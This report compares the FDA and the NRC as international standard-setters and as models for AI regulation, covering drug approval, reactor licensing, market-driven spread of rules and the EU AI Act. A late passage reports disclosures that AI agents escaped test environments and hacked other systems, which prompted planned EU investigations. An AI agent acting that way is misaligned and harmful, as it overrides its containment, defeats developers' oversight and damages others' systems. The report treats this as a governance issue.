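# The FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as international standard-setters, and as models for governing AI

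## What the two agencies do and how a national rule reaches other countries

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a company may build and run a civilian nuclear reactor there. Neither agency can give orders to a foreign government, but drug companies in Europe and Asia plan their trials with the FDA in mind, and countries that bought American reactors have asked NRC staff to help inspect them. In recent years, people debating how governments should control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have also used the two agencies as reference points.

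### Drugs: proof before sale

In the early twentieth century an American company could sell a medicine without submitting any information to the government. A 1906 law banned mislabelled and adulterated drugs, but officials had to prove violations (Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*). From 1912 they also had to prove that a seller making false claims intended to defraud. In one case a jury sided with the seller of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed promoted for diabetes, even though the government produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it.

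After taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that contained a chemical related to antifreeze, 107 people died, many of them children. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which for the first time required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. But if FDA officials did not act on an application within a set period, the company could start selling the drug.

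Congress closed that gap in 1962. Thalidomide, a sleeping pill from a German firm, had been linked to the births of thousands of malformed babies in Western Europe, and newspapers reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept it off the American market. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments, passed that October, required companies to provide substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug worked. They also required the FDA to approve each drug explicitly before it could be sold, whereas previously a company could sell a drug if the agency didn't object.

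A company today starts with laboratory and animal tests. Before it gives the drug to people it files an investigational new drug application, which contains the animal results, manufacturing information and the plans for the proposed studies. FDA reviewers have 30 days to assess it and can impose a "clinical hold" if, for example, the study would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. Three phases of trials follow, and the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, gives typical figures for each:

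| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Tolerable dose and acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | More safety data, and the design of Phase 3 | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug benefits patients, and rarer side effects | About 25–30% |

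Multiplied together, these shares imply that only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 get past Phase 3. After Phase 3, the company submits its results in a new drug application, a massive dossier on which the FDA bases its decision. After approval, officials continue to collect reports of side effects, and they can demand new warnings or, in rare cases, take the drug off the market.

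The details of this procedure have changed over time. From the 1960s the FDA expected two rigorous trials for each new drug. Congress loosened that standard in 1997, and many recent drugs reached the market on a single pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive. In February 2026 FDA Commissioner Marty Makary and a deputy, Vinay Prasad, announced that one trial would become the default, as The Independent reported in *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). In June the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a pilot scheme to start first tests in humans sooner. Foreign governments that follow American practice are therefore relying on a standard that the United States can change without consulting them.

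Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the general form of this system approval regulation. A firm must test its product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the duty to test and the regulator's power to refuse strengthen each other. A regulator usually wants more evidence than the firm would gather on its own, so the threat of refusal leads the firm to test more, and to test in the way the regulator prefers. The tests give the regulator grounds for its decision. A government that only required firms to publish test results would learn something about their products but could not use the results to stop a sale.

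### Reactors: permission to build, permission to run

The NRC's powers go back to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which Congress passed soon after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech had promised to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries. The act prohibits anyone from operating a commercial reactor without a licence. It also made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from it. By the early 1970s many Americans worried that the commission was putting promotion ahead of safety. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission. Promotion and research went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and licensing and regulation went to the new NRC, which opened in January 1975. According to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), Congress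 also split the work because it expected the industry to keep growing and thought it needed a regulator's full-time attention. Five commissioners, no more than three from one political party, head the agency.

The original licensing route has two steps. The NRC first decides whether to grant a construction permit, then decides whether to grant an operating licence once the plant is built. A company that took this route could spend years building a plant before it knew whether it could run it. The NRC therefore also offers a combined licence, which settles the safety questions before construction starts. The licence sets the criteria the finished plant must meet, and the commissioners must find that the plant meets them before it operates. The NRC can also certify a standard reactor design once, so that later applicants do not have to argue the same points again. An initial licence typically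 runs for 40 years, and the agency can renew it for 20 years at a time. It can also revoke a licence or fine the holder up to $372,240 per violation per day.

Drug regulators and reactor regulators both step in twice, once before the risky work begins and once before the product goes into general use. Their evidence differs because nobody can run several hundred reactors and count the meltdowns. Reviewers check a reactor design against engineering requirements, and engineers supplement this with probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates accident frequency from the chances that individual parts and safety systems fail. They begin with an event that could start an accident, such as the loss of outside electricity, and trace which safety systems would have to fail before the fuel was damaged. Suppose that a plant loses outside power once in ten years, that its backup generators fail to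 start one time in a hundred, and that the remaining cooling equipment fails one time in a thousand. Damage by that path would occur about once in a million years of operation (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001). Adding the frequencies for all the paths gives an estimate for the plant. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and a flood that could disable both the generators and the cooling equipment would make the true risk far higher.

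All of this concerns nuclear safety, meaning the prevention of accidents. Safeguards are the separate controls and inspections used to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. A reactor can do well on one and badly on the other, for example by running safely while supplying a weapons programme. Governments have also accepted much more outside control over safeguards than over safety. The United States made safeguards a condition of its nuclear help from the 1950s, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 made inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body in the United Nations system, central to the arrangement. On safety, according to the NRC's history of its international assistance program, states guarded their sovereignty so carefully that for decades no binding international agreement on standards was possible.

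### How a rule crosses a border

Both agencies have limited authority outside the United States. A company may not sell a drug in the United States without the FDA's approval, according to *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (Dabrowska and Thaul, 2018). Health ministries in other countries can still approve drugs the FDA rejected or reject drugs it approved. The 1974 law gave the NRC only one international duty, licensing nuclear exports. When environmental groups asked the NRC to assess how an American-made reactor would affect the environment in the Philippines, the commissioners replied that public health there was a matter for the Philippine government.

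American rules and decisions have nonetheless reached other countries by six routes:

1. Selling into a large market. A foreign company that wants American customers has to meet American requirements, wherever its laboratories are. An Indian manufacturer that hopes to sell a new drug in the United States must give the FDA the evidence it asks for.
2. Copying. A government writes another country's rules, or the design of its regulator, into its own law. A parliament might, for example, adopt the 1962 requirement that companies prove a drug works before they sell it.
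3. Reliance. A regulator uses another regulator's assessment when it makes its own decision. In November 2026 the FDA (2026) announced a Global Reliance Disclosure Program, through which companies can request the agency's review files for use by regulators abroad.
4. Rules carried by exports. A country that buys a complex technology tends to take on the safety standards of the supplier country, the one whose firms designed and exported it. Developing countries that bought reactors in the 1970s had no international safety standards to guide them and used those of the exporting nation.
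5. Export licences. The supplier's government refuses to let a technology leave until the buyer accepts certain conditions. American companies need the NRC's permission to export reactor fuel and some reactor components, including certain pumps and valves.
6. Training and peer review. Regulators teach their foreign counterparts and inspect one another's work. The NRC supports more than ten IAEA review missions in an average year.

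Of these, only an export licence lets American officials block a purchase that a foreign government wants to make. The rest depend on a company wanting sales or on another government judging that American work is worth using. It is also hard to measure how much each has achieved. Carpenter and Ezell note that dozens of national and regional regulators now approve medicines much as the FDA does, but similar rules can come from imitation or from separate reactions to the same disaster.

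*A review of international initiatives on pharmaceutical regulatory reliance and recognition* (Sachdeva, 2024) quotes the World Health Organization's definitions of both terms. Under reliance, a regulator may give significant weight to another's work but still reaches its own decision, while under recognition it routinely accepts the other's decision as sufficient. Ten Southeast Asian states adopted a form of recognition in 2009, when they agreed to accept one another's inspection certificates for medicine factories, which spared manufacturers repeat inspections. The FDA's new programme supports reliance, since it shares the reasoning behind an approval and leaves the decision to the regulator that receives it. *FDA Opens Review-File Sharing Program for Eligible Drug Applicants* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the programme starts with tentative approvals under PEPFAR, the American programme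 against HIV abroad, and is due to open more widely in January 2027.

Harmonisation happens earlier in the process, when several regulators negotiate common technical requirements that each then applies to its own decisions. Regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States began doing this for medicines in 1990, through what is now the International Council for Harmonisation. One result was a common application format, which lets a company prepare much the same dossier for several authorities. The FDA has influence there as a founding member, but it has to bargain for the rules it wants.

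### Why these agencies come up in debates about AI

The AI systems at issue are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Carpenter and Ezell add that such systems usually cost a great deal to develop, have capabilities that people can misuse, and pose risks to society as well as to individual users. Several leading developers keep their best models on their own computers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model acquires in training) anyone can download and run. The FDA can order a faulty drug off the market, but no agency can recall an open-weight model that people in many countries have already copied.

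Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and prominent critic of the AI industry, recommended an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI" at a congressional hearing in 2023. Microsoft and other organisations proposed licensing in the same period. Their schemes variously covered the development of models, their release, or the large data centres where companies train them. A federal advisory committee called for a system for reporting harm from AI, modelled on the FDA's system for reporting side effects. White House officials have since compared the review of AI models with drug approval.

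The drug model is attractive because it puts the burden of proof on the company and lets officials act before anyone is hurt. Nuclear regulation addresses two other problems: an accident in one country can harm its neighbours, and the same technology has civilian and military uses. Governments therefore added export controls and international inspections to their domestic licences. This appeals to people who fear that AI could help someone build a weapon or that a failure could spread across borders, because the nuclear institutions were designed for similar problems.

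Carpenter and Ezell complain that much of this debate has relied on "vague metaphors", and they stress that approval regulation works only under certain conditions, including that officials can identify the product and measure its risks. Most of the proposals concern what the US government should demand of companies under its jurisdiction. Blocking sales in the United States would not by itself stop a foreign developer from releasing a model elsewhere, and if that model had open weights, Americans could download it too.

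## Rules that bind whoever sells into a large market

A drug company that ignores the FDA gives up more than half of the world market. IQVIA (2026), a firm that compiles drug sales data, puts the American share at 53%, up from 49% in 2021, and Europe's at 24%. American sales came to $906.5 billion in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Top 10 Pharmaceutical Markets Worldwide, 2025* (2026). China came second with $117.5 billion, counting only hospitals, and Germany third with $77 billion. Few companies can afford to develop a new drug and then stay out of the United States, so they follow American rules in hospitals and factories where the FDA has no authority of its own.

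### From a foreign hospital to an American pharmacy

A company in Seoul can test a cancer drug on patients in Korean hospitals without the FDA's permission. But if it later wants to use the results in an American application, it has to satisfy 21 CFR 312.120, the federal regulation on foreign trials run without an American investigational new drug application. The trial must be well designed and well conducted, and the investigators must have followed good clinical practice, a standard for running and reporting trials that includes review by an independent ethics committee and informed consent from the participants (FDA 2012). The agency must also be able to check the data by inspecting the trial site, according to FDA slides. The company has to plan for all this before it enrols the first patient, because it cannot ask for consent after the trial is over.

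The FDA can also change the standard. The regulation used to require that foreign investigators follow the 1989 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of research ethics by the World Medical Association. FDA's *Human Subject Protection* (2008) replaced the declaration with good clinical practice. Doctors in other countries had no vote on the change but had to follow the new standard if they wanted their data to count in an American application.

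FDA approvals depend heavily on foreign evidence. In fiscal year 2008, 80% of the applications the agency approved included data from foreign trials, according to PharmaTimes' *FDA inspecting fewer than 1% of foreign trial sites, OIG report finds*. Drug Discovery and Development reported that 8% had only foreign data. The FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots Summary Report 2025* covers the 46 novel drugs the agency approved that year and the pivotal trials on which it based its decisions. Most of these trials were multinational, and 80% of the participants in the cancer trials were outside the United States. For two drugs, one for hand eczema and one for use before stem cell transplants, 0% of participants were in the United States.

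In *Acceptance of Clinical Studies Conducted in Nonus Settings by the FDA*, Kloc, Lukomska and colleagues calculated the share of novel drugs whose pivotal trials had less than 5% American participants. It rose from 4% in 2017 to 9% in 2023 and 22% in 2024. On the FDA's 2025 list, five of 46 drugs (11%) fell below the same threshold, so 2024 may have been unusual. In 11 of the 18 cases that Kloc and colleagues examined, the FDA was satisfied that the disease and the results were similar enough across ethnic groups. In several others it asked for more studies after approval. The agency would now like companies to run more of their trials in the United States. RAPS's *PDUFA VIII* describes a proposal to halve the application fee for companies that include data from at least one Phase 1 trial begun in the United States after October 1, 2027.

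Hospitals where the trials take place must be open to FDA inspection, but inspectors visit very few of them. HHS (2013), the health department to which the FDA belongs, found that for applications approved in fiscal 2008, the FDA had inspected 1.9% of domestic trial sites and 0.7% of foreign ones.

Factories face closer supervision. A plant abroad that makes drugs for Americans must register with the FDA and meet the same manufacturing requirements as a domestic plant. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, describes three kinds of inspection:

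- Before approving a drug, the FDA may send investigators to verify the records in the application and check that the plant can make the product properly.
- Once a drug is on sale, they make surveillance visits, which the agency assigns with the help of a risk ranking.
- They also visit for cause, for example after complaints from patients.

GAO counted 621 foreign and 444 domestic FDA inspections in fiscal 2023, together 36% fewer than in 2019. The FDA blamed the fall partly on a shortage of investigators, who were leaving faster than it could replace them, in part because of the travel. *Official Highlights Foreign Drug Manufacturing Oversight Challenges Faced by FDA* covers a GAO official's testimony to Congress that the pandemic had also left a backlog of plants the FDA had never inspected or had not visited within five years. Recovery has been slow, with a separate count in FDA Law Blog's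 *Somewhere in Time* giving 989 drug quality inspections in fiscal 2024, compared with more than 1,300 in 2019.

In GAO's figures, about 58% of registered drug plants were abroad, and so were about 58% of the inspections. These figures do not show that the FDA neglects foreign drug plants in favour of domestic ones. The figures in the FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* for fiscal 2025, which also covers medical device makers, work out at roughly one inspection for every 21 registered establishments abroad, compared with one for every eight at home. The shortfall in foreign inspections is therefore probably greater for devices than for drugs.

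Foreign plants, however, have often known when inspectors were coming, which gave them time to clean up or tidy their records. In 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced visits. Miller and Zeta report in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* that the FDA's India office made 47% of its inspections without notice in fiscal 2025 and 87% in the first part of fiscal 2026. At the China office, the share rose from 19% to 61%.

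The FDA cannot close a factory in another country, but it can keep the factory's products out of the United States. Under section 801 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, officials may refuse a shipment that appears to violate the law, without proving in court that the goods are defective. The agency can also issue an import alert, which lets its border staff detain all shipments of a given product or from a given company without examining them. The importer then has to show that the goods comply, and if it fails it must export or destroy them. The FDA issued 75 new import alerts for drug makers in fiscal 2024, according to GMP Publishing's *FDA 2024 Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*, and 39% of them concerned sites in China.

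Border staff need such lists because they cannot test everything. Miller and Zeta write that the FDA reviewed nearly 75 million import lines in fiscal 2025, covering food, drugs and other products. That year it collected just over 25,000 samples.

In December 2022 the FDA began investigating an outbreak of drug-resistant infections among Americans who had used contaminated eye drops from Global Pharma Healthcare, an Indian manufacturer. Some patients lost their sight and some died. According to GAO, investigators who inspected the factory found several deficiencies, including a failure to follow procedures for preventing microbial contamination. Companies can sell some over-the-counter drugs, including these drops, without FDA approval. No application prompted an inspection before the drops went on sale, so the agency depended on surveillance to find the problem. It blocked further imports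 in early 2023, after people had become ill. The FDA had the legal power to keep the drops out all along, but it did not know enough about the factory to use it.

### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of European Union rules beyond Europe. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes two versions of it. In the de facto version, companies change the products they sell elsewhere. In the de jure version, other governments adopt similar laws. Bradford gives five conditions for the de facto version: a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, targets that cannot easily escape those rules, and a product that is hard to divide into separate versions for separate markets. These conditions can be tested equally well on American drug regulation.

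The American drug market is clearly large enough. The FDA also has the expertise to judge an application and the power to reject it, which are the capacities that matter most here. It has less capacity to oversee foreign factories, as the eye drops case showed.

Strictness matters because a lenient rule changes nothing for a company that already meets a tougher one elsewhere. Health policy researcher Robin Forrest credits the FDA with the most rigorous approval standards but warns that it has been approving drugs faster and on less certain evidence (*The size of the US pharmaceutical market*, 2023). The FDA's plan to make one pivotal trial the default could weaken the agency's influence. If European regulators insisted on two trials for a particular drug, a company that wanted to sell in both markets would still run two, and Europe would in effect set the standard.

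Drugs also meet the condition that the rules be hard to escape. The FDA's rules apply to any company that sells drugs in the United States, so a company can't avoid them by moving abroad. Patients can't easily avoid them either. A cancer patient in Ohio is unlikely to fly abroad for an unapproved medicine, and the alternatives at a local pharmacy have to meet the FDA's requirements too.

The last condition, that the product is hard to divide, holds for some parts of a drug but not others. Forrest explains that companies usually run one set of trials for the whole world, design it mainly to satisfy the FDA, and submit the same data to other regulators. A second, cheaper set for less demanding countries would make little sense when the first already exists.

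Other governments can still force companies to run some separate trials. At an Institute of Medicine workshop in 2013, Peter Honig of AstraZeneca said that China, South Korea and Taiwan required tests in their own populations, while India, Mexico and Vietnam wanted specific numbers of their nationals in the trials. A company that tries to satisfy every government with one trial has to reserve places for each country, and Honig said the required percentages sometimes add up to more than 100 percent.

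Approval decisions can differ between countries more easily than the evidence behind them. The FDA withdrew its approval of Avastin for metastatic breast cancer after finding that the drug did not extend patients' lives or improve their quality of life, and that it raised the risk of serious side effects. Other countries kept it available for that use. The manufacturer could sell the same drug everywhere and promote it in each country only for the uses allowed there. The American market therefore has more influence over how companies test a drug than over what other regulators conclude from the tests.

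### One version or two

A company that has decided to meet a strict country's rules must choose what to sell everywhere else. It can extend the strict standard to all its customers, or it can keep a second version for countries with looser rules. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that the fixed cost of meeting the strict standard drops out of this comparison, because the company pays it either way. Two amounts remain:

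- *E*, the cost of extending the standard: higher production costs elsewhere, plus any profit lost because customers there find the product dearer or less useful.
- *D*, the cost of dividing the product: developing and maintaining a second version, keeping separate records, and making sure each customer gets the right one.

The company keeps one version if *E* is smaller than *D*, and splits if it is larger.

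Suppose a drug maker's factory meets American standards. The numbers here are invented. Making each pack to that standard costs an extra $0.50, and the company expects to sell 100 million packs outside the United States over ten years, so *E* is $50 million. A second production line with looser controls would cost $80 million, plus $30 million for extra testing and paperwork, so *D* is $110 million. The company therefore saves $60 million by making every pack to the American standard. If it expected to sell 300 million packs elsewhere, *E* would rise to $150 million and running two lines would be cheaper. The break-even point is 220 million packs.

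An AI company faces the same choice with very different numbers. Suppose complying with a European rule makes its model slightly less useful, and applying the rule worldwide would cost the company $30 million in lost profit outside Europe. If it can comply by adding a filter for European users, a second version might cost $1 million. If the rule affects how the model is trained, training and maintaining a separate one might cost $250 million.

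| Invented case | Extending the standard (*E*) | Dividing the product (*D*) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, 100 million packs sold elsewhere | $50 million | $110 million | One version |
| Drug, 300 million packs sold elsewhere | $150 million | $110 million | Two versions |
| AI model, filter for European users | $30 million | $1 million | Two versions |
| AI model, change to training | $30 million | $250 million | One version |

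Siegmann and Anderljung call the last two cases late and early "forking". In their example of a late fork, Tesla used a software update to limit its driver assistance system in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A requirement to use more representative training data would force an early fork, because the company would have to collect the data and retrain the model.

A third option is to leave the strict market or enter it later. A company will do this if it expects compliance to cost more than it would earn there. That is rarely a sensible reason to keep a new drug out of the United States, but it can be for an AI product in Europe, especially if the company only wants to wait a few months until its lawyers are comfortable.

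### A prediction about European AI rules

Siegmann and Anderljung applied this reasoning to the EU's AI Act in August 2022, when it was still a proposal. They tentatively concluded that parts of it would change products outside Europe, because multinational companies already served Europe's large market, the rules were likely to be strict, and the EU had the expertise to write and enforce them. They thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because they did not expect American law to be stricter.

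They expected the result to vary by product. The proposal concentrated on "high-risk" uses of AI, an estimated 5–15% of the European AI market. Medical devices were among the strongest candidates because, as with drugs, much of the development cost goes into studies of safety and effectiveness that manufacturers don't want to repeat. Credit scoring was a weak candidate because national or regional companies do most of it under local rules. Many government uses were also weak candidates.

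They also considered each duty separately. A company that sets up a risk management system or writes technical documentation for Europe can use it elsewhere at little extra cost, so they expected these practices to spread. A notice telling people that they are talking to a chatbot costs almost nothing to show, whether worldwide or only in Europe, so they thought it would spread only if customers came to see disclosure as a mark of a trustworthy company. Requirements to train on local European data could work against a global standard, since other regions might need models trained on other data.

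The original proposal did not mention general-purpose models, which companies can adapt to many tasks. Siegmann and Anderljung thought it might affect such models anyway. For example, a company building a hiring tool on one might demand that the developer help it meet the rules. The two researchers judged an effect plausible for large developers if the final law included something like a French proposal to cover these models directly.

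### What has happened since

The final law, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. Because the maximum fine depends on global turnover, it can be large even for a company that earns little in Europe. A hypothetical company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion even if only a twentieth of its turnover came from Europe.

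An amendment has postponed the high-risk rules, on which Siegmann and Anderljung based much of their prediction, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It is too early to know whether the act will lead companies to build hiring tools and medical devices to European standards worldwide. Some may prepare early, but they also have a reason to wait, since the dates could move again.

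The first serious use of the Commission's powers may concern general-purpose models. On December 4, 2026, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly already asked the companies how they contain and test their models, The Next Web wrote in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the Commission cannot act on these incidents because the AI Act exempts research.

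The FDA avoids that argument by making research part of the application. It can refuse to consider data from a hospital in Seoul unless the investigators followed good clinical practice, so it does not need general authority over the hospital. The AI Act has no equivalent approval step for general-purpose models, so a developer can put one on the European market without the Commission's permission. The Commission then has to find a violation and act on it. If the research exemption covers tests that companies run before release, Europe will have much less influence over what happens in American laboratories than the FDA has over foreign trials.

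Companies have meanwhile been willing to withhold products from Europeans. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, and it did not bring them to European iPhones until the following spring. In July 2024 Meta told Axios it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. Apple cited the EU's competition rules for large digital platforms, and Meta's difficulty was with privacy law, so neither case was mainly about the AI Act. Both fit another of Siegmann and Anderljung's predictions, that much of the EU's platform legislation would have little effect on products elsewhere because companies could cheaply treat Europe differently.

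Models that a developer changed worldwide because of the AI Act are harder to identify, since companies rarely explain why they altered their training or testing. In a precedent from social media, Google and Facebook applied a European code of conduct on illegal hate speech to their services worldwide, according to Siegmann and Anderljung. They suggest that a few dominant companies can coordinate on a common standard without putting any of them at a disadvantage to the others.

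### Is a model easier to split than a drug?

An AI developer can apply European rules to European users alone when the rules cover something it can change after training. It can filter outputs, switch off a feature or add a notice for those users, and it can usually identify them by their internet addresses or the app store they use. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the cost of identifying European customers to be low, provided that regulators accepted a good-faith effort. Some users will hide their location, but that matters little to the company unless regulators hold it responsible for them. A drug maker has no comparable option, because although it can print a different leaflet for each country, it cannot adjust the evidence on which each approval rests.

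Offering a separate version for Europe loses most of its advantage when a rule concerns training. Developers spread the cost of a large model over all their customers, and a separate European model would require much of that spending again. They therefore have more reason to build only one model as training costs rise. Siegmann and Anderljung cited an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, and noted that the computing power used to train the most advanced models was doubling about every six months.

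Safety testing is also hard to divide by market, for much the same reason as a clinical trial. If tests done for the European Commission show that a model helps people make a biological weapon, the developer knows this about the model it sells in Texas as well as in France. It could add safeguards only in France, but it would then have to explain to an American court why it had left a known danger in place for everyone else. Siegmann and Anderljung raise this possibility for risk management in general. They add that fear of such liability might instead push some companies towards separate products and risk teams, so that a fault found in Europe would not count as a fault elsewhere.

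Access to open-weight models is harder to control by market. When Meta released multimodal models with downloadable weights later in 2024, its licence excluded individuals and companies based in the EU. The licence split the market legally at almost no cost, but it does not stop someone in Berlin from obtaining a copy. The Commission can threaten a developer with a fine if the developer has sales or staff in Europe. A developer with neither has little to lose, and the calculation of *E* and *D* gives it no reason to follow European rules.

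## Governments that copy another country's rules

Foreign drug companies follow American rules because they want American customers. Some governments have also written those rules into their own laws, which apply even to companies that never sell in the United States. Unlike regulators that rely on individual FDA approvals, the regulators in these countries decide for themselves which drugs to approve, but they ask companies for much the same evidence in much the same order.

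*Reputation and Power* (Carpenter, 2007) is a history of the FDA's drug regulation by a political scientist who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?* In it, Carpenter lists Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Germany, Great Britain, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland among the countries whose regulators model themselves on the agency. He adds that some of them also define themselves against it.

### Five procedures and when they spread

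Carpenter's book traces several FDA procedures into later laws abroad. The table follows the summary in Healthcare Economist's *How the FDA has influenced pharmaceutical regulation in other nations*, but corrects three American dates and adds some detail on manufacturing.

| Procedure | United States | Adopted elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Standard application and review | Developed 1938–55, form published 1955 | West Germany 1961, Japan 1962, European Economic Community (EEC) 1965, France 1967 and 1978, Britain 1971, China 1985, Australia 1989–90 |
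| Phased trials and rules for trial plans | 1963 | Britain 1963, EEC, Netherlands, Norway and Sweden 1975, West Germany 1978, Australia 1989–90, China 1999 |
| Bioequivalence (proof that a generic drug acts like the original) | Rules from 1973, final 1977 | World Health Organization (WHO) 1975, EEC 1983, Australia 1990 |
| Guidelines for clinical evaluation | 1971 | Britain 1974 and 1977, EEC 1975, Japan 1992, China 1999 |
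| Good manufacturing practice | 1963 | WHO 1969, South Korea 1977, many others in the 1970s |

The summary dates the first bioequivalence regulations to 1979 and the final ones to 1978, which cannot be right. *Bioequivalence* (Carpenter and Tobbell, 2011) describes a series of rules issued between 1973 and 1977, and the FDA dates the final regulations to January 7, 1977. The 1979 date may come from the first "Orange Book", a list of drugs that pharmacists could treat as interchangeable, which the agency published that January. The summary also dates the manufacturing rules to 1956, but according to a WHO timeline (2017), Congress did not authorise the FDA to require good manufacturing practice until 1962, and the first regulations followed a year later.

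Even when the dates are right, saying that a country "adopted" another's rules can mean very different things. West Germany's 1961 law required companies to register their medicines and report how they had tested them, but not to prove that the medicines worked. A second law, in force from 1978, added that requirement, bringing West Germany roughly to the American standard 17 years after the first law. Because many German doctors and patients used herbal and homeopathic medicines, legislators gave these their own expert committees and easier standards of proof, an exception that the FDA would not have recognised.

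### Why governments copied the FDA

A health ministry that wants to regulate drugs cannot easily work out which regulatory system saves the most lives, because it would have to compare countries that differ in many other ways and wait years for the results. Copying the rules of an agency with a reputation for getting things right is faster.

Carpenter attributes the FDA's influence to its reputation. By his account, the agency built that reputation with several audiences at once. The public saw it as a protector, scientists considered it rigorous, and companies feared its power to keep their products off the market. In an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, he distinguished three kinds of power that the FDA holds. Directive power lets it order companies to take actions such as recalling a drug. Gatekeeping power lets it keep a drug off the market. Conceptual power lets it shape the terms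 in which other people think, such as what counts as a "Phase 2 trial" or as evidence that a drug works.

The first two depend on American law, but the third works anywhere. A ministry that set up a drug regulator in the 1980s could hire people who had learned the FDA's vocabulary from textbooks or industry jobs, and the companies it dealt with already had staff who prepared American applications, so a different system would have meant retraining everyone.

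The thalidomide case greatly improved the agency's reputation, with help from politicians. A former FDA official, reviewing Carpenter's book in *Asterisk*, writes that Senator Estes Kefauver's drug reform bill was failing in 1962 when his subcommittee leaked the story of Frances Kelsey to a *Washington Post* reporter. The article appeared in July, President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the bill in October.

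The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, objects that the FDA learned about the birth defects only when the public did, after reports from Germany and Australia. The American company then withdrew its application. Kelsey deserves credit for refusing to approve the drug on the evidence she had, but she did not know that it caused birth defects. Foreign governments may therefore have admired the agency for slightly more than it did. This doesn't undermine Carpenter's argument about the agency's influence, because people act on a reputation whether or not it is fully deserved.

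In 2000, 61% of Americans thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective. By 2006, after the agency had been slow to act on evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks, the figure was 36%. Despite this fall in the FDA's reputation, China largely copied its approach in drug review reforms that began in 2015, with help from American regulatory experts, according to the Asterisk review. Chinese drugs' share of the world's drug licensing deals has since risen from almost zero to 26%, though heavy investment probably also contributed.

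This suggests that foreign officials care more about an agency's standing among experts and companies than about its popularity at home. Market access is a simpler explanation that also fits. Chinese companies that wanted to sell or license drugs in the United States needed data the FDA would accept, and a Chinese regulator that asked for the same data saved them from doing the work twice. Carpenter names the size of the American market as a source of the FDA's worldwide reach, so reputation and market access are hard to separate.

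### Would other countries have acted anyway?

Companies sold thalidomide in 46 countries, and WHO estimates that 10,000 babies were born with deformities as a result. The disaster gave governments a reason to check drugs before sale, even without an American example. In 1963 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, passed a resolution on the evaluation of drugs, and Britain set up a committee on drug safety. Britain's phased trials are recorded under the same date as the American regulation, which left little time to study the American system.

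But thalidomide cannot explain every entry in the table. West Germany passed its first drug law in May 1961, six months before the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide. Australia and China adopted most of these procedures more than twenty years after the disaster. A shared scare can also lead governments to act without leading them to choose the same sequence of trials. An official citing the foreign rule, or an arbitrary detail appearing in both laws, would be better evidence of copying.

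Britain's first response, the committee of 1963, had no legal power to stop a drug, unlike the FDA. Companies promised not to test or sell new medicines without the committee's agreement. It looked mainly at safety, whereas American law by then also required proof that a drug worked. Parliament passed a licensing law in 1968, and the system began operating in 1971. British companies then needed a licence to sell a new drug, much as American companies needed FDA approval.

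British officials followed the Americans more closely on bioequivalence. Two tablets with the same amount of the same active ingredient can have different effects, because the coating or filler changes how much of the drug reaches the blood. In 1967 the American company Parke-Davis compared its antibiotic, chloramphenicol, with generic versions and found that volunteers absorbed some at very different rates. The FDA took nine generic versions off the market. In 1969 it began asking makers of generic drugs to show that the body absorbed their products properly, years before it issued its final regulations.

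Britain started requiring absorption data for new drug products in September 1972. According to Carpenter and Tobbell, the government looked to the FDA for guidance on how to set its standards. But Britain adopted the demand for data without the research programme that supported it. Robert Smith, a pharmacologist at the University of Sheffield, complained that the government had not followed the FDA in paying for comparative studies of drugs already on sale, and noted that few British hospitals or universities had the expertise to do them.

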